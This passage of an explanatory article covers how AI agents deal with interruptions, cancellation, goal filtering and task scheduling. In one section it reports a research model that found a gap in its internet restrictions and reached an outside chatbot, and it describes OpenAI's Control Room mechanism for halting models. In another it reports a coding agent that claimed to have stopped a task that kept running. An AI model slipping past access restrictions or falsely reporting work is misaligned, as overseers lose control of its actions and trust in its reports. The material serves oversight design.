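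The message sometimes turned a success into a failure. This could only happen to tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, and there were few of those. The counts for all six models and all three kinds of change add up to 335 runs that succeeded without the message, and 70 of those tasks, about one in five, failed with it. For Mistral Large 3, retractions broke 10 of the 21 tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. *When Users Change Their Mind* calls such failures rare for additions, which broke between one and five tasks per model as a share of all 165 tests. Revisions broke at most two tasks per model, and retractions broke between five and ten.

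Some of these failures may be chance, because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next without any interruption. But one in five is too many to assume that a small clarification is harmless. On the four tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without an addition but failed with one, it took about 22 more actions on average when the addition was made.

An agent can receive a message and still not act on it. In one case, a user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University would take longer, and the agent opened the map's directions page, filled in a starting point and requested a route. The user then said the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box and reported a comparison based on it. In the successful run, it changed the box and had the website recalculate the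 routes before answering. The contents of the form are therefore better evidence that the agent has dealt with a change than a reply such as "Understood, starting from Randyland".

The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. The paper concludes that large models use their earlier work well, while smaller ones are hindered by it. Its evidence for the smaller models is shaky because the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical, website by website, at three of the four arrival points, which looks like a copying error.

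Further tests gave agents up to three messages in one task, mixing the three kinds. Success rates generally rose with each message. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three. Each message contained a piece of the request that the agent needed, and an agent that received only one was left with an incomplete or mistaken request, so the results don't show that frequent interruptions help agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two, even though it had more of the information.

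Newer models have come out since these tests, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. The benchmark's design is a bigger limitation than the age of the models. Unlike the billing correction, its messages were not intended to invalidate work already done. None of them introduces an unrelated goal, such as the flight to Lisbon, so an agent never has to decide whether to return to the first task afterwards.

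### Stopping a task

A cancellation withdraws the whole task, whereas a retraction withdraws only one condition. None of InterruptBench's messages cancels a task. Handling a cancellation can require more than stopping work. If the developer cancels the billing repair at 9:45, a command is running, half the records are in the new format, and the agent may already have emailed a colleague to say that the new format is coming.

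Researchers studied this problem in software agents long before language models could run tools. In *On the life-cycle of BDI agent goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010) examined agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent may drop, abort, suspend or resume a goal at any moment, and Thangarajah and colleagues argue that its designers must define what each of these does. They give formal rules for a goal's whole life, from adoption until it no longer matters, including what happens to the plans and smaller goals beneath it. They also draw attention to maintenance goals, which an agent keeps even while the desired condition holds. For example, an always-on agent asked to keep a customer's inbox free of spam can never finish the job, so its goal ends only if somebody cancels it.

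A user who says "stop" to a voice assistant may want it to stop talking or to cancel a task, and Deng and colleagues built their harness to keep the two separate. If the user talks over the assistant, the speech ends and the background work continues, so an impatient "yes, yes, all right" doesn't end an hour-long search. But a user who interrupts with "wait, not that flight" has also stopped only the speech, and the booking may still go ahead until the frontend agent sends a cancellation request. Even then, the booking may continue, because each backend declares which controls it supports and cancellation is optional.

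Cancelling the work itself can fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues tested five times whether each of three coding agents could stop a background task. One reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running. Another stopped its task properly. The third could list its background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Cancellation can fail partly because an agent's identifier for a task may refer to a wrapper, a small program that launched the work, and ending the wrapper doesn't necessarily end the work.

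In the billing repair, trying to cancel the date conversion could do more harm than letting it run if the command doesn't actually stop. After the developer cancels, the agent could confirm the cancellation and begin restoring the old format while the original command is still writing the new one. A careful harness would check that the process has exited and that the records have stopped changing before it reported success.

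Ending the process also doesn't undo what it has already done. Operating systems usually signal a program to close before forcing it to, which gives it time to save files and release locks. Li and colleagues list a stop signal with this kind of grace period among the mechanisms that agents still need. With such a signal, the conversion could finish writing its current record and save its place before stopping.

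Cleanup beyond that depends on the task. The agent can convert the records back if it knows which ones it changed, and Li and colleagues propose a log that records each step before the agent takes it and can undo the reversible ones. The agent can't unsend the email to the colleague, only send another, and Li and colleagues say researchers first have to define what undoing such effects would mean. A harness that allows cleanup has to permit more tool calls after the user thinks the task is over, but one that treats "cancel" as "take no further action" will leave the database in two formats.

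It is easier to arrange the work so that a cancellation leaves less to clean up than to undo changes afterward. In the customer-service version of Alibaba's system, a tool that changes an order or a flight first prepares the change and shows it to the customer, while the backend agent pauses. The tool makes the change only after the customer approves it, so a cancellation before then leaves nothing to reverse.

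### Halting the model from outside

All the methods so far rely on the harness around the agent to stop it, which is a weakness if the harness is faulty or the agent itself is the source of the danger. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 a research model at OpenAI found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

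In November the company announced a central system for halting research jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software obtains a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
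3. The inference engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, which marks it as terminated.
5. The inference engine refuses the job's later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from step 3. The engine gets so many requests that it relies on a cache of recent answers, which may briefly still list a terminated job as authorised. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, so jobs stop.

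OpenAI placed the check in the inference engine because its researchers write the jobs' code in many different ways and change it often, while the engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. A stop at this level works even if the job's software ignores it, as happened with the coding agent that reported a stop that hadn't occurred.

The halt is reliable because it does so little. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's process may continue to run after the halt, but it gets no more output from the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another action or clean up after itself, so people or other software have to do the cleanup. A command the agent has already issued can still run to its end.

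The 35 seconds also begin only when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. That time was part of the trouble in September, when the automatic stop's failure left staff unsure whether the run should have been stopped. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published figures on how often it has used the system or how many halts followed false alarms.

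Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and the company has separate ways to take down the models that serve its customers. It is not meant for users who want to cancel a task, such as booking a flight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the protections around it, including training the most capable models without live internet access and isolating each job from the computer it runs on. Those measures limit what a model can affect before someone stops it. An office agent needs access to email, payments and customer records to be useful, so there is more to put right than with a research job, even when someone stops the agent promptly.

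## When a new goal deserves attention

A harness can deliver a message within seconds, but the agent still has to decide how much thought to give it. Suppose the agent repairing the billing program also watches a shared inbox, several Slack channels and a monitoring system, and forty items arrive in an hour. Working out what each one means for the repair would leave little time to do the repair, but if the agent reads nothing until it has finished, it will miss the developer's instruction to leave the records alone.

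An agent can't be sure which new goals matter without examining them, but examining them takes time away from its current tasks. Since the 1960s, researchers have mostly dealt with this problem by splitting the examination into stages. The agent checks every new goal very quickly, then thinks carefully about only the few that seem to warrant it.

### Queues and interruptions

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon asked how a mind that does only a few things at a time can serve many needs. His first answer was to put goals in a queue. Someone who gets thirsty while mending a roof, for example, can finish the roof and then drink. A queue works if the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each arises well before it must be met. An agent with a light workload and no close deadlines meets both conditions, so it can take requests in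 turn.

A queue fails when something can't wait, such as a fire. Simon argued that a mind facing such demands needs an interrupt system that checks almost continuously for any condition that justifies an interruption, and can set aside the current work when it finds such a condition. The checking can run in parallel with the work, or a single processor can switch rapidly between the two. The mind may later resume the interrupted work or abandon it.

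An alarm that keeps sounding may also repeatedly interrupt the response to it. Simon thought that practice reduces the need for interruptions. In his example, an unskilled cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist watches the road as part of riding and can go on talking. Similarly, an agent can make checking for messages part of its task by doing it between small batches of records.

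Simon attributed much of emotion to this interrupt system. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) also traced emotions to motives that disturb processes started by other motives. Sloman, a philosopher, then developed the idea of a filter that would protect a mind's limited capacity for thinking from most of these disturbances.

### The robot nursemaid

*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) sets out a detailed design for such a filter. Its example is a simulated nursery of robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill, or start hitting one another when an area gets crowded. Simple robot nannies patrol and report problems to a nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the nursery that does most of the planning and sends the nannies instructions. The nursemaid can't respond to every report, so it tries to keep as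 many babies safe as possible.

Each report carries an intensity, which its sender works out by a simple rule:

| Report | What sets its intensity |
|---|---|
| A baby is close to a ditch | The distance to the ditch: the shorter, the higher |
| A robot's battery is low | The remaining charge: the lower, the higher |
| A baby is injured | The number of injuries and of babies in the area |
| A robot is dead | Nothing: the intensity is always high |
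| A baby is missing | The time since the last news of it, and its age |

The goal's insistence is based on the intensity and is a quick, rough estimate of how important and urgent the goal is. Insistence determines only whether the nursemaid considers a goal at all. A filter holds back goals whose insistence is below a threshold, which rises when the nursemaid is planning for something important and urgent. A report of a half-empty battery might get through when little else is happening, but not while a baby is rolling towards a ditch.

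A more accurate estimate would require the thinking that the filter is meant to protect. Beaudoin and Sloman therefore accept that the filter will sometimes block goals that matter and let through goals that don't.

Once a goal has passed, the nursemaid can assess it more slowly in four respects:

- **Importance** is how much the goal matters, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A goal that serves a vital end may still be unimportant if there are other ways to reach that end.
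- **Urgency** is how the costs and benefits change with time. At a quarter to five, someone has fifteen minutes to catch the five o'clock train, after which it is too late. A student who loses five points for each day an essay is late faces a gradual loss instead. Urgency can also rise and fall, as it does for planting seeds.
- **Cost** includes the time needed to make a plan, the resources needed to carry it out, and any other goals the agent would have to give up.
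- **Opportunity** is a situation that makes a goal cheaper than usual. If a strong nanny, which can carry two babies, is already taking one to the recharge point, a second baby nearby can go too.

The nursemaid doesn't always complete this assessment. If a baby is at the edge of a ditch, working out how long a plan would take only delays carrying it out. The assessment also helps the nursemaid decide which accepted goal to pursue first, which is a separate problem from whether to consider a goal.

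Beaudoin and Sloman illustrate the design with a sequence of events:

1. The nursemaid finds that one area is overcrowded. A nanny reports that a baby elsewhere has a low battery.
2. The nursemaid deals with the crowding first, telling a nanny to move a baby out.
3. It starts planning for the low battery, but its monitoring, which runs alongside the planning, finds that another baby is missing. The missing baby is old, so the signal is intense and interrupts the planning.
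4. The nursemaid asks every nanny what it can see and sets itself a reminder to send out a search if the baby doesn't turn up.
5. While it waits for news, it returns to the low battery and has a nanny take that baby to the recharge point. To avoid crowding the area there, it has another nanny move a baby out.
6. There is still no news, so it sends a nanny to the one section nobody has been watching.

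Meanwhile, a third baby's battery is also running down, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it. The design allows such omissions because the nursemaid would never finish anything if it attended to every problem.

The nursemaid also has to record which problems it has already handled, because several nannies may report the same baby many times. An office agent needs a similar record when one software fault sets off a dozen alerts.

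The nursemaid can rely on the intensities the nannies send because the nannies all follow the same rules. But people in an office who want a quick answer may mark every email "urgent", and an agent that trusted those labels would soon have a useless filter. The agent would instead have to estimate insistence itself, for example from who sent the message and whether it mentions a file the agent is changing.

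The 1991 paper was a proposal and reported no results from a working nursemaid. Wright and Sloman later built part of the architecture and ran it in a simulated world (*MINDER1*, 1997). They showed that interactions between the parts could produce perturbance, their term for a partial loss of control over attention, although nobody had programmed it in. A filter can therefore limit distraction without preventing it entirely.

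An agent that generates its own goals may have any number of them, and beyond some point it spends most of its effort keeping track of them. In *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, Norman (1997) addressed this workload by attaching an alarm to each goal and varying the threshold to control how often alarms triggered. A goal could also exist well before it needed attention. For example, an agent asked on Monday to check in for Thursday's flight to Lisbon could hold that goal without its alarm triggering until check-in opened.

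### Bold and cautious agents

The nursemaid design does not specify how readily an agent should drop a plan it has already started. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this question in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent earned points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and they measured its effectiveness as the share of possible points it earned.

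Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long the agent took to plan. The world kept changing while the agent planned, so a slow planner could finish a route to a hole that had already disappeared.

The first experiments compared agents that reconsidered their plans on a fixed schedule. A cautious agent made a new plan after every step, an intermediate one after four steps, and a bold one only after completing its plan. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because a new plan would usually be the same as the old one. When the world changed very fast, cautious agents did better because bold ones often kept walking towards a hole that no longer existed.

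When planning takes time, an agent that replans often has less time to act. If making a plan takes two time steps, a cautious agent, which replans after each action step, spends two of every three time steps planning, while one that replans after four action steps spends two of every six.

Kinny and Georgeff then tried agents that kept to their plans until a particular kind of event occurred. The best one replanned when its target vanished or when a nearer hole appeared. An agent that replanned whenever any new hole appeared did worse than one that ignored all change, except in fast-changing worlds.

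The events differ in how often they call for a new plan. If the target hole has vanished, the current plan is useless. A nearer hole will often be a better target, and the agent can recognise one by comparing two distances. But most new holes are further away than the current target, so an agent that stops to replan for each one will usually make the same plan again.

Tileworld leaves out the damage an agent can do by abandoning a task partway through. An agent that turns away from a hole loses only the steps it has walked, but one that turns away from the billing repair may leave a database in two date formats. That potential damage, along with the time spent deciding whether to switch, would be a reason to finish a batch first.

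### When looking is worth the cost

A simple rule accounts for these results. An agent should reconsider its plan if

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that reconsidering will change the plan, *G* is the average gain when it does, and *C* is the cost of looking. In a slow-changing world, *p* is small, so a bold agent does well. A long planning time raises *C*. Waiting for a nearer hole restricts the agent to moments when *p* is high.

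Suppose that examining a message takes an agent 2 minutes, including the time to return to the repair. One message in 20 matters, and acting on it at once saves 30 minutes. The expected saving is 30/20 = 1.5 minutes per message, so an agent that examines every message loses 0.5 minutes on each one on average and would do better to ignore them all.

Now suppose a quick filter takes 0.1 minutes per message and passes 80% of the important messages and 10% of the rest. The agent then examines 13.5% of all messages: 4% that matter (0.05 × 0.8) and 9.5% that don't (0.95 × 0.1). Per message, the result is:

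0.04 × 30 − 0.135 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.83 minutes gained

The filter misses one important message in five, but the agent still does better than if it ignored every message, because about 30% of the messages it examines are important. The filter has to be fast, though. If it took a full minute per message, the agent would lose 0.07 minutes on each one and would again do better to ignore them all.

The same arithmetic shows why a fixed threshold is a poor choice. Suppose the agent is in the middle of a delicate step and would lose 10 minutes by stopping to examine a message. A filter with a higher threshold passes only 50% of important messages and 2% of the rest.

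| Policy | Minutes gained per message when looking costs 2 minutes | When looking costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything | 0 | 0 |
| Examine everything | −0.5 | −8.5 |
| Ordinary filter | +0.83 | −0.25 |
| Stricter filter | +0.56 | +0.21 |

The ordinary filter works better when an interruption causes little disruption, and the stricter filter works better when it causes a lot. This supports Beaudoin and Sloman's variable threshold.

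Filtering works poorly when a missed message could do great harm. If each look takes 2 minutes, as before, examining every message does better than the ordinary filter once an important message saves more than about 163 minutes on average. Messages from the developer about the current repair are probably that important, so an agent could let all of them through and filter only the alerts and general chatter. Averages are also a weak guide to rare disasters. If one alert in ten thousand reports that the database is being destroyed, a filter may appear to work well for months before it blocks that alert.

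### Later rules for reconsidering

Kinny and Georgeff chose each agent's policy before the run began. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge built an agent that decided during the run whether to stop and think. They took the idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who proposed treating thinking as one more action that an agent can choose. The agent estimates how much further thought would improve its next action, and stops to think only if that gain exceeds the loss from the delay.

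An exact estimate would often take longer than the thinking itself, so Schut and Wooldridge used a rough one in Tileworld. Their agent carries on while

distance to its target < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

Suppose the target is 4 steps away and the average distance is 10. If the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since it last thought about its plan, the right-hand side is 5 and it keeps walking. If it estimates three, the right-hand side is about 3.3 and it reconsiders. The agent estimates the number of new holes from how fast the world usually changes, without checking where they are.

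Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, in 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent lost the most effectiveness, and the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appeared and kept that rate fixed. The result depends on this information, which an office agent would rarely have.

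The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often as planning became slower, which seems to contradict the rule that an agent should reconsider less often when doing so takes longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear and vanish during longer planning, so the finished plan is more likely to be out of date. But their Tileworld formula also leaves out the time planning takes, although their general theory includes it. This omission may partly explain why the agent lost its lead in effectiveness.

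The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani criticised these proposals in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* in 2024. He starts from a requirement, set by Michael Bratman and his colleagues in the 1980s, that deciding whether to reconsider must take less effort than reconsidering. Otherwise, the agent may as well think everything through afresh each time. A check that takes less effort will sometimes give the wrong answer, because a perfect one would make the fuller deliberation unnecessary.

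Cariani finds a different fault in each of the earlier policies:

- Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who introduced Tileworld in 1990, had their agent reconsider when a new hole was worth sufficiently more points than its target. That works only if points are what the agent wants. An agent that needs three more points as soon as possible should turn to a three-point hole beside it, even if its current target is worth ten.
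- Kinny and Georgeff's fixed schedules respond to the passage of time, when what matters is how the world or the agent's own wishes have changed.
- The adaptive agent's formula uses two features of the grid and ignores others that matter just as much, such as how many points the new holes are worth.

A more general policy would compare how desirable the two options are overall, but working that out is most of what deliberation does. Cariani therefore proposes comparing them on one feature at a time, using only features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one such feature *i*,

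*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current option) > *τᵢ*

where *dᵢ* is how well an option does on the feature and *τᵢ* is the threshold for that feature. In Tileworld, a hole could trigger reconsideration by being worth many more points or by being much closer. Triggering it doesn't commit the agent to the new hole, because the full deliberation may still favour the old one.

For an office agent, the features that are quick to check might include a stated deadline or the amount of money involved. Cariani hadn't yet tested the proposal in simulation. The proposal applies only to options that answer the same question as something already in the plan. A second way to repair the invoices competes with the first, so it can trigger reconsideration. The flight to Lisbon answers a different question, and Cariani leaves new questions to the agent's ordinary deliberation. To apply the rule to the flight, the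 agent would have to treat "what should I work on now?" as a question that its plan has already answered.

### Noticing input while still thinking

All these policies assume that the agent can check for new events while it is busy, as Simon required. A language model in the usual loop can't do this while it writes out its reasoning. AsyncLLM, a framework of parallel text streams that Yakushev and colleagues published in September 2026, removes that limit.

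Each stream is a coroutine, a piece of a program that can pause while others run and then resume. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same words again. AsyncLLM keeps these results in separate blocks. Each stream writes to one block but can read several, in an order the developer sets. When one stream records an observation, another can use it when generating its next word, without stopping to reprocess all the text.

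In the system-monitoring version, the agent works like this:

1. The software cuts the incoming logs into chunks, each covering up to a second or about a thousand characters.
2. An event probe checks each chunk. The probe is the same language model with a prepared prompt, and it takes a single pass to judge whether the chunk deserves thought.
3. If it does, a background stream starts reasoning about the chunk while the probe goes on to later ones.
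4. A second probe checks whether the reasoning has produced anything to report.

Like the nursemaid's filter, the event probe selects what deserves attention. A bigger model doesn't necessarily make a better probe. On football commentary, where the agent had to pick the moments worth describing, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters identified 63% of events correctly, and one with 27 billion identified 55%. Mage-VL, a model trained for live video, identified 53%.

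Yakushev and colleagues first tested whether a model could use information that arrived while it was reasoning. They split each of 500 mathematics problems into an incomplete question and a missing detail, and supplied the detail after the model had started. In another test, they used 513 pairs of images, replacing a misleading image with a correct one. The models could revise their reasoning in both tests. As the new information came later, accuracy fell faster in the image test than in the mathematics test, partly because the model had sometimes already answered.

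They also had the agent play two scenarios from the video game Doom. A slower stream chose a course of action, such as turning towards an enemy, and a faster one turned it into moves frame by frame. The agent reacted much sooner than one that stopped to reason before each move, and it still benefited from reasoning. Yakushev and colleagues point out that, with this arrangement, a fast stream may take a harmful action before a slower one can intervene.

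In these tests, the new input always concerned the agent's current task. They are therefore good evidence that a model can notice new input while it thinks, but little evidence about whether it would correctly judge that an unrelated goal should replace its current one.

The monitoring test comes closest to the problem of too many arrivals. In each of its 34 tasks, the agent watched a running program's logs for trouble such as a memory leak. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

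| Agent | Tasks answered correctly | Model passes | Average share of events before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 21 | 8,452 | 100% |
| May answer after any chunk | 16 | 6,641 | 59% |
| Skips chunks that look unimportant | 9 | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM answered only two fewer of the 34 tasks correctly than the agent that read everything, a gap that could easily be chance, and it used fewer than half the passes. The saving in total computation is smaller, because one pass can serve several streams at once. The agent that skipped chunks was as quick as AsyncLLM but got fewer than half as many tasks right as the agent that read everything, so the time saved by a crude filter may not make up for the events it misses.

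The prompts for all four agents included an extra paragraph with instructions to focus only on problems with the program's resource use and to keep their reasoning short. Without this paragraph, the model thought at length about unrelated oddities in the logs and fell behind the live events, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

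## Deciding which goal goes first

Once an agent decides that a new goal deserves thought, it must choose which of its goals to work on first. Operating-system designers have compared rules for making such choices since the 1960s, and agent developers now borrow them. Each rule works well for a certain kind of task, but agents often have other kinds.

### Four ordering rules

| Rule | Which task runs next | What the rule depends on |
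|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The one that arrived earliest | No task is urgent, and none is very long |
| Fixed priority | The one with the highest rank | Someone can rank the tasks correctly in advance |
| Earliest deadline first | The one with the nearest deadline | Every task has a deadline, and there is time for all of them |
| Multi-level feedback queue | One from the highest queue, with long-running tasks moving down | A task's past behaviour is a good guide to its future |

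First come, first served is the easiest rule to predict, because users can work out their place by counting the tasks ahead of them. But if a two-minute question arrives just after the start of a six-hour repair, it waits six hours, even though answering it first would have delayed the repair by only two minutes.

Under fixed priority, each task has a set rank and interrupts any task ranked below it. A company might rank software faults above customer requests, and customer requests above tidying old files. The ranks don't change with deadlines, so tidying the files stays last even if an auditor needs them by five o'clock.

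A multi-level feedback queue orders tasks without anyone having to rank them. *Scheduling*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau, describes a version in which every new job starts in the top queue with an allotment of running time. A job that uses up its allotment moves to the next queue down. If a job gives up the processor sooner, for example to wait for a disk, it stays in its queue and gets a fresh allotment. Short jobs therefore finish quickly, even without advance information about which jobs are short.

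On an ordinary computer, a job that pauses often is probably dealing with a user, so it can reasonably stay in the highest-priority queue. But an agent pauses constantly to wait for tools, even during a nightly job that nobody is watching. *The Multi Level Feedback Queue*, a set of university notes, describes how a program can cheat to stay in the top queue by running for 99% of its allotted time and then requesting input or output. An agent could do the same by accident when it calls a tool.

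### The earliest-deadline guarantee

Earliest deadline first comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973), Liu and Layland studied computers that control equipment, where tasks like pointing an antenna at a spacecraft recur at regular intervals and must always finish on time.

Suppose task *i* recurs every *Tᵢ* seconds, takes *Cᵢ* seconds to run, and must finish before its next request. It needs a fraction *Cᵢ*/*Tᵢ* of the processor's time. The load is the sum of these fractions over all *m* tasks:

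*U* = *C₁*/*T₁* + *C₂*/*T₂* + … + *Cₘ*/*Tₘ*

Liu and Layland proved that a processor that always runs the task with the nearest deadline will meet every deadline if, and only if, *U* ≤ 1. When *U* is greater than 1, there is more work than time, so every rule fails. The other half of the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the processor misses a deadline at time *D*. Go back to the last moment before *D* when it was idle or working on something due after *D*, or to the start if there was no such moment.
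2. From then until *D*, a period of length *L*, it works only on requests due by *D*. These requests all arrived during that period, because the processor would otherwise have been working on them already.
3. Task *i* can make at most *L*/*Tᵢ* requests that both arrive and fall due in that period, so the total work is at most *L* × *U*.
4. The processor was busy throughout and still didn't finish, so the work took more than *L*. Therefore *U* > 1.

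Fixed priorities can't guarantee as much. The best fixed order gives the highest priority to the task that recurs most often. It guarantees that every deadline is met only if the load is at most *m*(2^(1/*m*) − 1) for *m* tasks, which is 83% for two tasks, 78% for three and about 69% for a large number. In one of Liu and Layland's examples, three tasks recur every 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and the two most frequent take 1 second each. With fixed priorities, the third task can take at most 1 second, which leaves the processor idle 22% of the time. Earliest deadline first allows that task up to 2.08 seconds, enough to keep the processor fully busy.

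The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Some are in Liu and Layland's paper, and Dr. Dobb's' *Real-Time Scheduling Algorithms* spells out others. Agents violate most of them:

| Condition | What happens with an agent |
|---|---|
| Requests recur at regular intervals | Users' messages come in bursts |
| Tasks don't depend on one another | The March invoices depend on the half-finished repair |
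| Each task always takes the same time | The same task may take several times longer on another run |
| The processor can interrupt a task at any point | The agent usually has to finish its current tool call |
| A task never pauses of its own accord | The agent waits for tools and for people's approval |
| Switching takes no time, or the running times include it | The agent has to reread its history, which takes a varying amount of time |

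Liu and Layland called regular requests and constant running times their least defensible assumptions. Where these don't hold, they suggested planning for the longest running time and the shortest interval between requests. That would be wasteful for an agent. If a task's longest run took ten times as long as its usual one, an agent that reserved time for the longest run would usually be idle for about 90% of that time.

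An agent can still follow the rule, which requires only deadlines. But nobody can promise that it will meet them.

### When switching helps and when it backfires

Suppose the billing repair needs six more hours and is due in ten. The developer now asks for a sales report that should take three hours and is due in four. The agent can finish the repair first or switch to the report and come back.

| What the agent does | Report finished (due at hour 4) | Repair finished (due at hour 10) |
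|---|---|---|
| Repair first | Hour 9, late | Hour 6 |
| Report first | Hour 3 | Hour 9 |
| Report first, losing half an hour at each switch | Hour 3.5 | Hour 10 |

Switching meets both deadlines, even if the agent loses half an hour bringing the repair to a safe stopping point and another half hour picking it up again. Liu and Layland's theorem covers recurring tasks, so it doesn't apply here, but a similar check works for one-off tasks that are all waiting. The total work due by each deadline must fit in the time before it. Without counting the time lost to switching, the agent has 3 hours of work due in the first 4 hours and 9 hours due in the first 10.

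Now suppose the report really takes 4.5 hours. An agent that switches finishes the report at hour 5 and the repair at hour 11.5. Both are late, and would be even if switching took no time. If the agent had finished the repair first, it would have met at least the repair's deadline.

Earliest deadline first is vulnerable to such mistakes because it picks the task with the closest deadline, even when that task can no longer be finished in time. A harness can limit the damage with a time budget. At hour 3.5, the agent has spent the planned three hours on the report. It can still finish the repair on time if it returns to it immediately, but every extra minute on the report makes the repair a minute late. The report may need another five minutes or another ninety, so this is a good time for the agent to give the developer a new estimate and ask which deadline matters more.

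### Starvation and priority inversion

Starvation occurs when a task waits indefinitely because others keep going ahead of it. If higher-priority requests take up a fraction *u* of an agent's time, a low-priority task with six hours of work takes about 6/(1 − *u*) hours to finish. That is 12 hours if *u* is 0.5 and 60 hours if *u* is 0.9. If *u* reaches 1, the task never finishes. Long jobs can also starve in a feedback queue, where the usual remedy is to move every job back to the top queue periodically.

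Priority inversion is harder to notice. A high-priority task waits for something that a low-priority task holds, while tasks of medium priority keep the low-priority one from running. The best-known case happened on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that landed on July 4, 1997. Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, recounts that the spacecraft began resetting its computer a few days into the mission. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, gave a first-hand explanation as the leader of its software team:

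1. A low-priority weather task took a lock on a shared list, which kept other tasks from using the list.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. A high-priority task that distributed data from the instruments needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks went on running, so the weather task couldn't release the lock.
5. The highest-priority of these tasks, which ran eight times a second, found that the data task hadn't finished and reset the computer.

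Jones wrote that each reset lost data. According to Reeves, the data already collected survived, but the rest of the day's activities were delayed until the next day.

The team fixed this with priority inheritance. When a high-priority task is waiting for a lock, the task holding the lock temporarily gets the same priority, so medium-priority tasks can't delay it. The spacecraft's operating system already offered this, but its maker had left it off by default for this kind of lock to improve performance. Reeves's team had seen a reset before the landing but couldn't reproduce it. The fault appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy, and the tests before launch had included less activity than there was on Mars.

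An agent could have the same problem with the billing records. Suppose the repair has low priority, the invoices due at noon have high priority, and a steady stream of emails has medium priority. The invoices can't go out until the records are consistent, but the agent keeps answering emails instead of repairing them. Priority inheritance would move the repair ahead of the emails, but the harness first needs a record that the invoices are waiting for the repair. An operating system gets this information from the lock, whereas an agent may have left the records half converted without locking anything.

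### Schedulers built for agents

Two projects from 2026 applied these ideas to groups of agents that share access to a language model. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) began with failure reports from six agent frameworks. In one report, a user's message waited more than six hours because background tasks occupied every slot.

AgentRM sits between the agents and the model and has three queues: one for users' messages, one for subagents' work, and one for background jobs such as logging. When a slot becomes free, the scheduler takes a turn from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. It moves long-running turns to lower queues and periodically moves waiting turns up. Every five seconds, AgentRM also checks for turns that have hung for more than 30 seconds and either revives or ends them.

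She tested it only in simulation. The table shows a heavy load of 280 turns, of which about 10% hung.

| Measure | First come, first served | Plain priority queue | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile delay | 640 seconds | 659 seconds | 323 seconds |
| Turns completed per minute | 14.6 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Turns that hung and held a slot for over 30 seconds | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Starved turns | 274 | 220 | 0 |
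| Turns delayed more than 30 seconds | 277 | 238 | 269 |

AgentRM halved the longest delays and ended starvation, but almost every user would still have waited more than half a minute. The larger figures in its abstract, an 86% cut in delay and a 168% rise in throughput, match a different scenario in which 30% of turns hung.

It is also unclear how much the three queues contributed, because AgentRM was the only scheduler that could clear hung turns. The simulation gave each attempt to revive a hung turn a 50% chance of success. When 30 turns arrived within three seconds and few of them hung, the 95th-percentile delay was 47 seconds with AgentRM and 50 seconds with first come, first served. Round-robin scheduling was slightly faster than both, at 45 seconds.

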